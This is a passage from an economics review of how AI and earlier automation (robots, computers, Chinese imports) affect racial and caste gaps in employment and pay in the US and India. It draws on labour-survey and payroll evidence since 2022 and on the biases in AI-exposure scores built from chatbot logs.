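A constant barrier can produce a larger pay gap over time. Suppose the combined skill and pay barrier is –0.3 in a job that requires one unit of abstract work. The penalty is 0.3 × 0.75, or 22.5 log points, in 1980 and 0.3 × 1.02, or 30.6 log points, in 2018. The gap grows by about 8 log points even though no employer has become more prejudiced.

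Over the whole period, Hurst and colleagues estimate that changes in pay for different tasks widened the wage gap by 7.0 log points, while weaker racial barriers narrowed it by 5.4, so the gap hardly changed. As a check, they followed individual men in long-running surveys. Between the 1980s and the 2010s, the wage gap narrowed by about 4 log points, though this estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero. After they adjusted for changes in pay for different tasks, the gap narrowed by about 9 log points.

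If AI raises pay for abstract work, it would widen the racial pay gap even if discrimination stayed the same. If it lowers pay for that work, the gap would shrink, though partly because White men's pay would fall.

### Caste and AI exposure in India

The Indian study by Mishra focuses on graduates, so it measures sorting among people with similar schooling. It uses the 2025 round of India's official labour force survey, which includes about 83,000 employed graduates. Mishra gave each graduate's occupation three exposure scores, taken from Felten and colleagues, Eloundou and colleagues, and the ILO's 2025 index.

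The results were nearly the same for all three scores. Compared with upper-caste graduates of the same age and sex in the same district, graduates from Scheduled Castes, the groups that Hindu society once treated as untouchable, were 0.24 to 0.27 standard deviations less exposed. Graduates from Scheduled Tribes, India's Indigenous communities, were 0.31 to 0.37 less exposed. Those from the Other Backward Classes, a large category of disadvantaged castes between the upper castes and the Scheduled Castes, were about 0.14 less exposed.

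Mishra identifies two reasons for this gap. One is that some graduates do not get office work. Farm or elementary jobs, such as labouring on a building site, employ 32.0% of Scheduled Tribe graduates and 24.6% of Scheduled Caste graduates, compared with 12.1% of upper-caste graduates. These jobs have almost no exposure on any of the scores.

The second route is that groups hold different jobs within office work. Among upper-caste graduates, 5.3% are software developers and 3.4% are finance professionals, compared with 2.1% and 1.9% of Scheduled Caste graduates. Managerial jobs are held by 9.4% of upper-caste graduates, but no managerial job is among the twelve largest occupations of Scheduled Caste graduates. About 11% of each group are teachers, so teaching does not explain the difference.

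The table shows how far each group falls below upper-caste graduates on the ILO's index, in standard deviations, as the comparison becomes narrower.

| Graduates compared | Scheduled Castes | Scheduled Tribes | Other Backward Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Same age, sex, district and type of area | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Also alike in whether they do farm or elementary work | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
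| Same age, sex, district, type of area and broad occupation | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

Farm and elementary work accounts for more than half of the remaining gap for Scheduled Tribes but only about a sixth for Scheduled Castes, whose disadvantage arises mostly within other kinds of work. Mishra cautions that these accounting steps do not prove cause. Caste affects exposure through occupation, so comparing people in the same occupation leaves out whatever kept others from entering it.

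Some of Mishra's other results fit the idea that hiring matters. In the public sector, where India reserves a share of jobs for disadvantaged groups, the gap is 0.14 for both Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, compared with 0.27 and 0.44 respectively elsewhere. Quotas are a plausible reason, although public and private employers also offer different kinds of jobs. For Scheduled Castes, the gap is larger among workers aged 15 to 30 (0.28) than among those over 45 (0.19), so it is not left over from an older generation.

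### Is low exposure a sign of exclusion?

Mishra argues that low exposure to AI, usually seen as safety, is for many Indian graduates a sign that they were shut out of better jobs long ago. A graduate who carries bricks cannot lose that job to a chatbot, but also cannot use one to earn more. On this view, exposure is a privilege, and AI will widen the pay gap between castes.

The main evidence is that exposed jobs pay better. Among salaried graduates, pay is 20 log points (about 22%) higher for each additional standard deviation of exposure on the Felten score, and 18 log points higher on the Eloundou score. On the ILO score, which measures how far AI could automate a job, pay rises with exposure up to about one standard deviation above the average occupation, then falls because the most automatable jobs are lower-paid clerical ones.

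Exposed jobs pay well, but these premiums are not evidence that AI raised their pay, because office and professional work paid well before chatbots existed. Mishra also notes that few Indian employers outside IT and finance have adopted AI.

The prediction of a wider pay gap therefore depends on whether AI mostly helps exposed workers or replaces them. If AI changes pay by 5% for each standard deviation of exposure, an exposure gap of 0.24 standard deviations would change the pay gap between Scheduled Caste and upper-caste graduates by about 1.2 percentage points. The pay gap would widen by that much if AI mostly helps exposed workers, as Mishra argues, but narrow if AI mostly replaces them. In the second case, low exposure would still be a result of exclusion, but it would also protect Scheduled Caste graduates from losing work.

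Mishra assumes that AI will assist managers, software developers and finance professionals. The ILO's index gives some reason to doubt this, since jobs at its two highest levels of exposure make up 18.9% of upper-caste graduates' work, compared with 13.6% for Scheduled Castes and 12.5% for Scheduled Tribes. If AI replaces those jobs first, upper-caste graduates could lose the most.

The argument also applies less well to groups that hold many clerical jobs. Black Americans, for example, could miss the gains of professional workers and still share the losses of clerks.

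### What remains when education is the same

Group gaps shrink but do not disappear when researchers compare people with the same education. Among Indian postgraduates, the exposure gap is 0.16 for Scheduled Castes and 0.25 for Scheduled Tribes, about two-thirds and three-quarters of the respective gaps among all graduates. In the United States, Black men earn about 20 log points less than White men with the same schooling. The 17.9% pay gap for immigrants also remains after researchers adjust for education, age, gender and location, according to Business Today.

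A remaining gap does not measure discrimination, because two people with the same level of education may have studied different subjects at colleges of different quality, speak the local language with different fluency, or want different jobs. Better data can account for some of these differences. *Wage Disparities across Immigrant Generations*, for example, compares immigrants and natives with the same level and field of education, then adds a comparison within the same occupation and workplace.

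A gap that disappears after adjustment would not prove that discrimination was absent either, because comparing people with equal schooling hides any discrimination in schooling itself. An adjusted gap can therefore overstate or understate discrimination. Audits avoid this problem for the first stage of hiring, where Braun and colleagues found that Black men received 13% fewer callbacks than White men with equivalent résumés. Audits do not show how much of the gap in jobs this difference in callbacks explains.

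Workers' own choices are the hardest part to interpret, because discrimination can shape them. For example, a Black man may avoid sales because he expects hostile customers. In the model of Hurst and colleagues, $\gamma_k$ includes both his decision and an employer's refusal to hire him, and researchers cannot separate the two using data on who holds which job.

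## What robots and computers did to racial gaps

Exposure scores estimate what machines could do. Economists can check whether unequal exposure leads to unequal losses by studying machines that American employers adopted decades ago. Industrial robots reduced employment more than twice as much among non-White people as among White people, but the wage gap between the two groups did not widen. Computers probably helped keep the Black–White wage gap from closing after 1980. Chinese imports also destroyed factory jobs, but Black workers fared better than White workers in that shock.

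### Robots and local jobs

Industrial robots are programmable machines that weld, assemble, pack or move materials without an operator. Their number in the United States grew about fivefold between the mid-1990s and 2014. Lerch (2025), in *From Blue- to Steel-Collar Jobs*, estimates that between 1993 and 2014 robots reduced employment by 4.5 percentage points among non-White Americans and by 1.8 points among White Americans.

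Lerch's *From Blue to Steel-Collar Jobs* (2021), an earlier draft, gives more detail on the method. Lerch divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, areas in which most residents also work, and estimated how exposed each zone was to robots:

$$\text{Exposure}_c = \sum_j \ell_{c,j} \times \Delta R_j$$

Here $\ell_{c,j}$ is the share of zone $c$'s workers in industry $j$ in 1990, and $\Delta R_j$ is the national increase in robots per thousand workers in that industry, adjusted for the industry's growth. If a tenth of a zone's workers make cars and carmakers add 50 robots per thousand workers, the zone's exposure is 5 robots per thousand workers. Lerch compared changes in employment between more and less exposed zones.

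Such a comparison could mislead, because firms may buy robots when business is booming, and a boom also creates jobs. Lerch therefore used the growth of robots in the same industries in seven European countries to isolate the part of American adoption that came from better and cheaper robots. He left out Germany, a heavy user of robots and a major trading partner, because its robots could reduce American employment through trade. He also adjusted for Chinese imports and the spread of computers.

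Lerch's non-White category combines Black, Hispanic, Asian, Native American and other workers, but the losses were largest for Black and Hispanic workers. The racial difference came almost entirely from people without a college degree and was about the same for immigrants and natives. In 1990 the employment rate was 7.9 percentage points higher for White Americans than for non-White Americans. This gap was shrinking, but robots slowed the decline.

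In the 2021 draft, robots reduced factory employment by about the same amount for White and non-White workers, even though non-White workers held a disproportionately large share of blue-collar jobs. The racial difference arose outside manufacturing, mainly in local services.

Lerch's main explanation is spillover. Displaced factory workers spend less at local businesses such as restaurants and shops, which then employ fewer people. The displaced workers may also take service jobs that other people would otherwise have held. Lerch suggests that discrimination in services may have added to the losses of Black and Hispanic workers, but he did not test this.

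Outside manufacturing, White and non-White workers lost similar numbers of jobs. But non-White people made up only about 15% of the average zone's population in 1990, so their losses were a much larger share of their employment.

Lerch's results depend on places where many non-White people live. When he gave every zone equal weight, the effect on the racial gap disappeared, because many zones have very few non-White residents. It returned when he included only zones with large non-White populations. His method also compares zones with each other, so it misses any jobs that robots created nationwide, for example by making goods cheaper.

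### Why the wage gap did not widen

Robots widened the employment gap but not the wage gap. According to *The uneven labor market impact of industrial robots* (2025), an American Economic Association article on Lerch's study, White workers' wages fell while non-White workers' wages stayed stable. Displaced White workers mostly took lower-paid service jobs, which pulled down the average White wage. Displaced non-White workers were more likely to leave the workforce and so drop out of the wage figures, which include only people with jobs.

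An invented example shows how this can hide a loss. Two groups each have ten workers, five earning $20 an hour and five earning $12, so both average $16. Two of group A's $20 workers lose their jobs and take work at $12. Two of group B's $12 workers lose their jobs and stop working.

| | Average wage of those still working | Average over all ten original workers |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | $14.40 | $14.40 |
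| Group B | $17.00 | $13.60 |

Judged by wages, group B is now ahead. Counting the two people who earn nothing, it is behind.

Lerch used repeated snapshots of each zone and did not follow individual workers, so he inferred from changes in group totals who moved to services and who left work.

### Computers and the stalled Black–White wage gap

Computers changed routine work in offices as well as factories, a shift economists call routine-biased technological change. Dicandia (2026), in *Technological Change and Racial Wage Gaps*, found that Black men moved into routine jobs, although economists usually expect this shift to move every group out of them.

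Dicandia, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, scored occupations by how much routine work they involve relative to abstract and manual work. She counted the top third as routine-intensive, a group that includes bank tellers, cashiers, file clerks and butchers. Between 1980 and 2000, the share of White men in these jobs fell from 23% to 19%, while the share of Black men rose.

The increase in routine employment came from Black men with no more than a high school diploma, and it was largest among the young. Black men with some college education left routine jobs, as White men did. Surveys miss many men in prison, and the imprisoned share of Black men rose from about 1% to 4% over these years, so the trend could partly reflect a change in which men the surveys reached. Dicandia thinks this is unlikely, because routine employment rose among Black men of all ages.

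Over the same two decades, the average wage gap between Black and White men barely changed. Dicandia split the change in the gap into a part due to workers' characteristics, such as schooling and occupation, and a part due to different pay for the same characteristics. Differences in pay for the same characteristics shrank for most men, which would have narrowed the gap, but changes in occupations and in what they paid tended to widen it. Clerical work was the only type of job in which the changing mix of Black and White workers noticeably widened the gap.

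The racial gap narrowed among lower-paid men but widened among higher-paid men. In the third of commuting zones with the most routine work in 1980, it narrowed only for the lowest-paid 40% of men, while elsewhere it narrowed for the lowest-paid 60%. This is consistent with computers slowing Black men's progress, but those zones may have differed in other ways.

### Dicandia's model of statistical discrimination

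To explain why technology could move Black men into routine jobs, Dicandia built a model with manual, routine and abstract jobs. A worker with ability $\theta_i$ produces this much in a job of type $j$:

$$v_{ij} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \theta_i$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is what anyone can produce in job $j$, and $\beta_j$ is how much ability adds. Ability adds nothing in manual jobs, something in routine jobs and the most in abstract jobs, so the workers employers rate highest take abstract jobs.

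Employers do not observe ability directly. They see a signal $s_i$, such as an interview or a reference, which equals ability plus a random error. Dicandia assumes that the error is larger for Black workers. Employers then combine the signal with average ability $\mu$:

$$E[\theta_i \mid s_i] = (1 - w_r)\,\mu + w_r\, s_i, \qquad w_r = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \sigma_r^2}$$

The weight $w_r$ depends on how much ability varies ($\sigma^2$) and on the error in the signals for race $r$ ($\sigma_r^2$). The larger the error, the less weight employers put on an applicant's own signal. Because the error is larger for Black applicants, employers rate a Black applicant with an excellent interview below a White applicant with the same interview, and a Black applicant with a poor interview above a White applicant with an equally poor one. This is statistical discrimination, in which employers who lack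 good information about a person rely on an average. It bunches the ratings of Black workers around the middle.

Technology then makes routine jobs easier. Dicandia's example is desktop publishing, which let less skilled people do work that once required a trained typographer. In the model, $\alpha_R$ rises and $\beta_R$ falls. Some manual workers now qualify for routine jobs, and some of the best routine workers do better in abstract jobs because ability now pays less in routine ones.

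Whether the share of a group in routine jobs rises depends on how many of its members are near the rating needed for each type of job. Suppose ability has a standard deviation of 1, and the error in the signal has a standard deviation of 1 for White men and 2 for Black men. The rating needed for a routine job falls from 0.05 below average to 0.15 below, and the rating needed for an abstract job falls from 0.60 above average to 0.45 above.

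| | Move from manual to routine | Move from routine to abstract | Change in routine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 5.6% | 6.4% | –0.8 points |
| Black men | 8.7% | 6.7% | +2.0 points |

In the model, more Black men move up into routine jobs because their ratings cluster near the lower threshold. With other thresholds, both groups could leave routine work, so the model shows only that statistical discrimination could produce the pattern. Dicandia did not measure how accurately employers judge Black and White applicants. The simplest version of the model also wrongly predicts that a larger share of White men than of Black men work in manual jobs. She suggests correcting this by letting average ability differ between the groups, and notes that discrimination could cause such a difference by discouraging Black workers from investing in skills.

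Hurst and colleagues attributed the same stalled gap to rising pay for abstract work, which fewer Black men did. The two explanations are compatible, because Dicandia's mostly concerns men with less schooling, and she accepts that rising pay for abstract skills helped widen the gap among the best-paid men.

### What automation explains about wages

Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 50% to 70% of the changes in the American wage structure between 1980 and 2016 to automation. They divided workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and whether they were born in the United States, then estimated the share of tasks each group lost to automation. The estimate was high for groups that did a lot of routine work in industries where robots, specialised machinery and software had reduced workers' share of income.

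Groups that lost more tasks had slower wage growth. Real wages fell by 12% in the fifth of groups that lost the most tasks and rose by about 26% in the groups that lost the least. Between 1950 and 1980, before most of this automation, wages had grown by about 50% in all the groups, which makes it less likely that they were already on different paths. The estimate is about 50% when Acemoglu and Restrepo let displaced workers compete for other groups' jobs, which spreads the losses more widely.

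This figure describes differences in wage growth across all 500 groups, which are defined by race and four other characteristics, so it does not apply to the racial wage gap. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that automation explains about 80% of the rise in college graduates' pay advantage and only a small part of the narrowing between men's and women's pay. They give no such figure for Black and White workers. Some White groups were also hit hard. White men aged 26 to 35 without a high school diploma lost about a quarter of their tasks.

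The Black–White wage gap among men also changed little after 1980, so there was little change for automation to explain. Automation may still have offset gains from weaker discrimination, but showing this would require a separate estimate.

Their employment results do support Lerch's account of people leaving the workforce. Groups that lost 10 percentage points more of their tasks had employment rates about 4.4 points lower, mostly because people had stopped looking for work.

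### Where routine workers go next

Dicandia's surveys covered different men in different years, so they do not show which jobs routine workers moved into. *Tasks and Black-white Inequality over the Long Twentieth Century* (Gray, O'Keefe and colleagues, 2024) compared the jobs of the same men ten years apart. It linked census records from 1900 to 1940 and, for recent decades, used a survey that has followed American families since 1968. It ranked occupations from 0 to 100 on three kinds of task: routine manual work that requires dexterity, physical work that requires strength, and analytic work that requires education and reasoning.

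Among men who started in equally routine jobs, White men tended to move up into analytic work, which pays the most, while Black men were more likely to move into physical work, which pays the least. This was true both before the Second World War and in recent decades. Black men also had more trouble staying in analytic work. Over ten years, they fell about 10 places further down the analytic ranking than White men who had started at the same level. Before 1940, the difference was about 20 places.

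Gray and colleagues did not study a particular machine, so they cannot attribute these moves to automation. Black and White men in equally routine jobs may also have had different schooling or lived in places with different opportunities. But in the pre-1940 census records, large differences remained even between Black and White men who had started in the same occupation, industry and county.

The gap in tasks narrowed considerably between 1940 and 1980 and has changed little since. Gray and colleagues estimate that the racial wage gap would be about 20% smaller today if Black men's jobs involved the same mix of tasks as White men's, so a wage gap of 20%, for example, would fall to about 16%. Before 1970, the same mix of tasks would have closed up to half of the gap. These estimates assume that pay for each task would not change if many more Black men did analytic work.

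Gray and colleagues also report that routine manual work declined at a similar rate for Black and White workers after 1980, whereas Dicandia found a rise for Black men up to 2000. The studies define routine work differently. Gray and colleagues ranked jobs by dexterity, while Dicandia's score falls if a job also involves planning or physical coordination, and it counts many clerical jobs as routine. Whether computers seem to have trapped Black men in routine work therefore depends on which jobs count as routine.

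### Chinese imports, where Black workers did better

Imports can destroy factory jobs much as robots do, and American imports of Chinese goods rose quickly after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. *Racial and Ethnic Inequality and the China Shock* (Kahn, Oldenski and Park, 2022) separates how exposed each group was from how much it lost at a given level of exposure. Like Lerch's study, it compares commuting zones and uses data from other rich countries to exclude purely American causes.

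| Compared with White workers | Black workers | Hispanic workers |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to imports, 2000–2012 | 15% lower | 21% higher |
| Factory employment, at equal exposure | Similar loss | Similar loss |
| Other employment, at equal exposure | 3.8% better | 2.1% worse |
| Effect on the employment gap | Narrowed by about 3 points | Widened, then recovered by 2018 |

The two middle rows compare groups in the same kind of zone, for an increase in import exposure close to the national average.

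Black workers were less exposed mainly because many lived in parts of the South that faced less import competition. They were also less likely to work in manufacturing, which employed 5.7% of working-age Black adults in 2000, compared with 8.3% of working-age White adults. Hispanic workers were more exposed because they often worked in industries such as textiles and toys, where China was expanding.

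Differences in exposure explain almost none of the 3-point narrowing of the Black–White employment gap. Black workers in less affected zones lost fewer factory jobs but also gained less from growth in other sectors, and the two effects cancelled out. The gap narrowed because Black workers in exposed zones moved into other work more successfully than White workers did, mainly in trade, transport, warehousing and professional services. Kahn and colleagues found no sign that these Black workers accepted lower relative wages to do so.

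The main reason may be that Black workers had less to lose. Automation and Japanese competition had pushed many of them out of manufacturing in the 1980s, and by 2000 those who remained had lost much of their earlier advantage in union membership and factory pay. White workers still earned more in factories than they could elsewhere. Among workers who left a factory job for another employer in 2000, 76% of Black workers moved to a different sector, compared with 68% of White workers.

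Hispanic workers' larger losses seem to come from lower average schooling and from working in construction, which collapsed in the housing crash of the late 2000s. When Kahn and colleagues adjusted for such characteristics, the gap with White workers disappeared.

These estimates compare Black workers with White workers in the same places. Black workers in exposed zones did not clearly do better than Black workers elsewhere, so imports did not necessarily help them. Several methods give a similar relative gain for Black workers, but some estimates are too imprecise to rule out no effect.

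Lerch's results for service jobs are the opposite of those of Kahn and colleagues, even though both studied losses in manufacturing. One reason may be that imports also create work, since someone has to transport and sell the goods. Many firms that closed factories also expanded in design, research and management. Robots left more of the work inside the factory, so they created fewer jobs in the surrounding services. The studies also cover different periods and places. Lerch's data begin in the 1990s, and robots were most common in the old industrial regions around the Great Lakes.

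Lerch's broad non-White category may also hide differences between minority groups. In his 2021 draft, Chinese imports had no significant effect on the gap between White and non-White workers. If Black workers gained relative to White workers while Hispanic workers fell behind, as Kahn and colleagues found, a combined category would show little change.

### What carries over to AI

AI, like robots, could cause spillover job losses, because displaced workers spend less whichever technology replaced them. If an insurance company replaces clerks with software, nearby cafés, shops and cleaning firms may lose business. Black and Hispanic workers in those firms could then lose their jobs even if their own tasks have almost no exposure to AI. Exposure scores leave out this risk, so low exposure offers less protection than it appears to. Spending could instead rise if AI raises the remaining office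 workers' pay.

Studies of AI and racial gaps also need to track both employment and pay. If displaced workers from one group leave the workforce while those from another take worse jobs, wages alone will make the first group look better off.

The direct losses from AI may fall on different people than those from robots. Robots mostly replaced manual workers without degrees, whereas White and Asian Americans are more exposed than Black and Hispanic Americans to AI that reads and writes. Lerch told the AEA that women might be more exposed to AI than men, the reverse of what he found for robots. His estimate for non-White workers therefore cannot simply be applied to chatbots, although it may be a better guide to the effects of AI-controlled robots.

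Workers may also find it harder to move out of shrinking jobs than they did in the past. White men left routine jobs for analytic ones, but AI can now do much analytic work, so there may be fewer of those openings. Black workers recovered from competition from China partly by moving into retail, transport and professional services. McKinsey expects employment in retail and transport to shrink, and professional services are among the fields most exposed to AI.

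Dicandia's model suggests that AI could reduce or increase discrimination, because employers have poorer information about Black applicants. If AI lets less skilled people do professional work, as desktop publishing did for typesetting, ability would matter less to employers and the poorer information would hurt Black applicants less. If AI instead makes the best experts much more productive, the poorer information would hurt Black applicants more.

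The pace of change may also differ with AI. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) found that the mix of American occupations was more stable between 1990 and 2017 than at any other time in nearly 150 years. Most of the evidence on robots and Chinese imports comes from those years. If AI changes occupations faster, more displaced workers will compete for the same openings at the same time, and groups that already have more trouble moving into better work could fall further behind than they did when robots spread.

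## What job data since 2022 show for different groups

American payrolls show no sign of widespread job losses from AI so far, but young people are finding less work in the most exposed occupations. Researchers do not yet know whether this has widened racial gaps. The most detailed payroll study has no results by race, and the estimates that do separate Black, Hispanic and White workers depend on which exposure score is used.

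### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a company that runs payroll for American employers. It follows a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using the GPT-4 ratings of Eloundou and colleagues.

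Employment in these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. It grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, which is slower growth but not displacement across the economy.

Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed jobs. This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

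This shortfall arose because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Young workers left their jobs at a lower rate than before in both exposed and unexposed occupations. Base pay changed little, though the records don't include bonuses, overtime or shares.

Young workers' employment fell most where people use Claude to automate tasks. Each one-standard-deviation increase in this use was associated with about 10 percentage points less employment growth. Using Claude to augment work had no such association.

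Brynjolfsson and colleagues present all this as description and not as proof that AI is the cause, and some of their own checks weaken the case:

- **Education.** Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell 18 points behind the least exposed fifth. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves that gap to 9 points. Either something else has hurt graduates, or AI hurts them by doing what they learned at college.
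- **Earlier trends.** Exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT. Of the roughly 30-point fall since mid-2020, about 13 points only reversed that boom.
- **National surveys.** Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points in the ADP records but 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large annual census survey, where it was not distinguishable from zero.

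The two sources show very similar results for professional, information and financial services. They differ most on education, health and public administration, where the national survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed jobs than in unexposed ones. Those sectors employ many Black women, so the payroll sample may be a poor guide to Black women's prospects.

### What the payroll study can say about race

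Brynjolfsson and colleagues report results by age, sex and region, but not by race. Young women's employment fell more steeply than young men's because women hold more of the highly exposed jobs. Among young workers in the most exposed fifth, employment fell by about 21% in the West, 13% in the Northeast, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. More than half of Black Americans live in the South, but the regional average doesn't show whether employment fell by similar amounts for Black and White workers there.

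A racial gap could widen because one group holds more of the affected jobs, or because employers cut hiring of one group more within the same jobs. Pew's 2022 figures allow a rough estimate of the first effect. If employment fell 19% behind in all the jobs Pew rates most exposed, the shortfall would equal 4.6% of Asian workers, 3.8% of White workers, 2.9% of Black workers and 2.5% of Hispanic workers. On that basis, AI would slightly narrow the Black–White employment gap. The second effect could outweigh this, and measuring it requires records that include race.

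### Unemployment and employment by race

The table uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), the official American jobs report.

| Unemployment rate | Nov 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 | Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 8.2% | 7.0% | 6.6% | 6.4% |
| Hispanic | 5.0% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| White | 3.9% | 3.6% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Asian | 3.6% | 2.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
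| Everyone | 4.5% | 4.2% | 4.1% | 4.0% |

The Black unemployment rate has been roughly twice the White rate for decades, so the size of the gap is not evidence about AI. Monthly changes are weak evidence too. *The labor market might be OK, but there are signs of stress* (Marketplace, 2026) reports that the Black rate fell all summer and then jumped a full point in September. *September's weak jobs report shows widening strain on Black workers* (Carrillo, 2026) presented that jump, from 6% to 7%, as a sign that Black workers had suffered most from a weak month, but more than half of the increase had reversed by November. The Asian rate rose by 0.7 points in November, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted as little or no change because its survey includes relatively few Asian workers.

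The unemployment rate also leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that the national rate fell in November because people left the workforce, which has shrunk by a million in a year. Black unemployment may have fallen partly for the same reason. Lerch found that when robots spread, displaced non-White workers were more likely to stop working altogether.

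The employment rate, the share of all adults who have a job, avoids this problem. The Economic Policy Institute's *A snapshot of Black employment trends under Trump 2.0* compares the first quarters of 2025 and 2026. The institute is a think tank that studies low- and middle-income workers.

| Share of Black adults with a job | Early 2025 | Early 2026 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men without a degree | 55.6% | 53.3% | –2.3 |
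| Men with a degree | 75.4% | 77.6% | +2.2 |
| Women without a degree | 49.4% | 50.0% | +0.6 |
| Women with a degree | 72.9% | 72.0% | –0.9 |
| All men | 60.5% | 58.8% | –1.7 |
| All women | 56.4% | 56.4% | 0.0 |

The employment rate for all Black adults fell from 58.3% to 57.5%, and their unemployment rate rose by 1.2 points to 7.6%. The Economic Policy Institute warns that the two years are not strictly comparable because of new population estimates.

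Chatbots mostly affect office work, so job losses from them should fall mainly on graduates and clerical workers. Men show the opposite pattern, with losses among those without degrees, many of whom do manual jobs, and gains among graduates. The fall among women graduates fits an AI explanation better, but it is less than a percentage point and could have other causes.

The payroll study allows a rough estimate of how much AI could add to unemployment. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of its sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. A 21-point gap in growth for that 57% amounts to about 12% of the age group, or at most 1.2% of all workers, over three and a half years. Even if none of these people found other work, that would add about a third of a point to unemployment each year. For AI to explain the whole 1.2-point rise in Black unemployment,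 its effect on Black workers would have to be almost four times its effect on the average worker.

### Other explanations

Employers were hiring few people of any kind. Payrolls grew by an average of 67,000 jobs a month in the year before November 2026, then shrank by 6,000. In such a market, people with jobs tend to keep them, while new entrants struggle to find work.

The Trump administration also cut federal jobs in 2025. The Economic Policy Institute found that Black women's job losses that year fell heavily on graduates and public-sector workers, and it blames the administration's policies. In January 2025 the administration ended federal diversity programmes, and many large companies then scaled back their own. If those programmes had helped Black applicants, ending them would reduce Black hiring even without new technology.

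Each explanation predicts a different pattern of losses.

| Explanation | Who should lose work | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak hiring | New entrants in every kind of job | Compare exposed and unexposed jobs among people of the same race and age |
| Federal job cuts | Government workers, whatever their exposure, from 2025 | Compare public and private employers within an occupation |
| End of diversity programmes | Black and Hispanic applicants compared with equally qualified White ones, from 2025 | Repeat the résumé audits of 2016 and 2017 |
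| AI | New entrants of every race in jobs that AI automates, after 2022 | Compare employers that adopted AI with similar ones that did not |

A general hiring slowdown is the explanation hardest to separate from AI, because both reduce hiring without causing many dismissals. Exposed jobs often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later, and a general hiring freeze would affect that age group more in exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar divergence among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that do not require a degree, which a freeze explains less well. Adjusting for interest rates hardly changed their 18-point gap, and adjusting for remote work reduced it to 15 points. When they adjusted for education as well as interest rates and remote work, the gap was 8 points and no longer statistically significant.

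ADP's records do not identify firms, so they cannot be used to compare employers that use AI with those that do not. Grouping states by Claude use instead shows that employment of the most exposed young workers fell furthest, by about 19%, in the states that use Claude most.

The timing suggests that AI was not the main cause of the rise in Black unemployment in 2025. The Black unemployment rate fell from 8.2% to 6.4% over the following year, while the employment shortfall among young workers in AI-exposed jobs kept growing. A one-off shock such as the federal job cuts fits this pattern better, unless the rate fell because many Black workers stopped looking for work.

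### Why chatbot logs can mislead

A separate difficulty is that many exposure scores now come from records of what people ask chatbots. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, argue that such scores mix up how much AI can do in an occupation with how many people in it use that chatbot. In their model, an occupation's score on one platform has three parts:

$$\text{score} = \psi \times \text{true exposure} + \text{task differences} + \text{random error}$$

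Here $\psi$ is the occupation's share of the platform's conversations divided by its share of all jobs. Chatbot users in an occupation may do different tasks from their colleagues.

Computer and mathematical workers hold 3.4% of American jobs but account for 32% of Claude's consumer conversations, so their $\psi$, the ratio of the second share to the first, is about 9.5. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs and account for 0.7% of conversations, a $\psi$ of about 0.08. If both groups had a true exposure of 0.3, multiplying it by $\psi$ would give scores of 2.85 for the first group and 0.024 for the second.

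Yin and Ogut then tested how much this matters. They used 13.1 million observations from the American Community Survey for 2015 to 2024 to estimate how employment changed after 2022 in more exposed occupations compared with less exposed ones. They repeated the estimate with ten scores, changing only the score each time.

All ten estimates were negative, but their size depended on the exposure score used. One standard deviation of exposure lowered employment by 0.12 percentage points when the score came from the earliest release of Claude's consumer logs, and by 0.22 points when it came from the latest. The two scores are 14 months apart, and Claude's users changed in that time.

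They also looked at the combined score that Anthropic published in March 2026, which weights the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues by Claude conversations. The estimate was negative when the score was built from consumer conversations, and positive but not statistically significant when it was built from business use.

Finally, they reweighted two of the scores by each occupation's share of jobs instead of its share of conversations. This shrank the estimate for Anthropic's combined score by 93%, from 0.139 points to 0.010. The estimate for Microsoft's Copilot, whose users more closely resemble the workforce as a whole, shrank by 42%, from 0.191 to 0.110.

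Yin and Ogut conclude that much of the original estimates reflects who uses the chatbot. Reweighting may instead make the combined score worse by giving large occupations higher scores because they are large, even if AI can do no more of their tasks. The unweighted estimate was fragile anyway, since leaving out the pandemic years of 2020 and 2021 cuts it from 0.139 to 0.003.

Reweighting also changes which jobs rank as most exposed, from statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries to customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers. This could raise the measured exposure of Black women, many of whom do clerical work. However, Pew's ratings, which do not use chatbot logs, also show White and Asian workers to be more exposed.

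The 19% shortfall in the payroll study is based on GPT-4's ratings, so it does not depend on chatbot logs either. But the study's best evidence that AI itself is responsible is its comparison of automating and augmenting use, which does rely on Claude's logs.

### Estimates by race and ethnicity

Yin and Ogut also ran their calculation separately for each group. The table gives the change in employment, in percentage points, for each standard deviation of exposure, with the standard error in brackets. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error is not distinguishable from zero.

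| Score | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, consumer use | –0.18 (0.04) | –0.54 (0.14) | –0.23 (0.07) |
| Claude, business use | –0.16 (0.05) | –0.24 (0.13) | –0.17 (0.04) |
| Microsoft Copilot | –0.07 (0.04) | –0.40 (0.15) | –0.09 (0.07) |
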